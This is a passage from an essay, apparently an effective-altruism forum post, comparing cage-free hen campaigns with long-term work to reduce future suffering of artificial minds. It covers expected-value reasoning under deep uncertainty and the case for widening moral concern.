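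The main argument against putting present suffering first is that future suffering could be far greater. At 8.5 cents per hen, $1 million would spare about 12 million hens. Suppose the same money could reduce the chance of a future in which 10²⁵ artificial minds, the number Sotala and Gloor cite for a single star, each suffer as much as a caged hen. Reducing that chance by about one in a billion billion would prevent as much expected suffering as helping the hens.

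Almost any useful project could plausibly lower the probability by that much, but it could also raise it by the same amount, and nobody can measure a difference this small. The calculation favours long-term work only for someone who has independent reasons to think it is more likely to help than to harm. People who find those reasons weak can reasonably prefer to help the hens.

Nick Laing made a related argument during the debate week, doubting that anyone could influence politics, economics or the welfare of AI systems 50 to 100 years from now. He expected future-focused work to lose almost all its value within 20 years, and asked for examples of such work from 20 years ago that still mattered. He made an exception for preventing a single catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, but that exception matters little to someone who counts only suffering.

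Defenders of long-term work can reply that helping people and animals today also has unpredictable long-run effects. Saving lives changes who is born later, how much meat people eat and perhaps how fast technology develops. If deep uncertainty prevents anyone from judging the total effect of an AI treaty, the same is true of a campaign for hens. But the campaign's effect on hens over the next few years can be judged more reliably.

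One answer is to set aside the effects that nobody can judge and act on the rest. This would strongly favour relieving present suffering, and it fits the common belief that we should help someone in agony even if we can't foresee the consequences. But a person who thinks suffering matters equally whenever it occurs needs a reason to ignore most of the suffering their choice might affect, and not knowing whether the choice would increase or reduce that suffering may not be enough. Someone who is unsure could split their money between the two kinds of work, so that at least some of it relieves suffering they can identify.

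### Wider moral concern

Campaigns for farmed animals might also have long-term benefits if they make people care about a wider range of beings. Much of the suffering that Sotala and Gloor fear would come from indifference to artificial minds, and people who accept that chickens matter may be quicker to accept that a computer program could matter too. Anthis uses similar reasoning to favour expanding humanity's "moral circle" over preventing extinction. A wider moral circle would improve the futures in which humans survive, whether or not those futures are good on average.

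Suppose that the human-guided future in the earlier example has a 60% chance of happening (another invented figure) and that wider moral concern would reduce its suffering by a tenth, from 2 units to 1.8. The expected benefit is 0.12 units. Someone who counts only suffering would value this more than moving one percentage point of probability away from misaligned AI, which is worth 0.08 units to them. A total utilitarian would much prefer the change in probability, which is worth 1.08 units to them.

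The benefit depends on what people come to care about. People who learn to value wild animals might want to spread wildlife to other planets, and concern for more kinds of mind could make some near misses worse. If space settlement favours those who care least about suffering, as Buhler argues, wider concern on Earth might have little influence on the settlers. Advocates can reduce some of these risks by promoting concern for suffering rather than admiration for nature or a wish to create more life.

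Changing people's values is also hard. 80,000 Hours says the number of vegetarians and vegans has stayed roughly flat over the past 20 years of animal advocacy, although most people already know the arguments. The campaigns against cages succeeded because companies could change suppliers without persuading customers to give up eggs. Similar pressure might lead AI companies to adopt protections for artificial minds before most people care about them. But switching to cage-free eggs cost companies a few cents per egg, so their decision to switch is weak evidence that AI companies would accept much higher costs to protect artificial minds.
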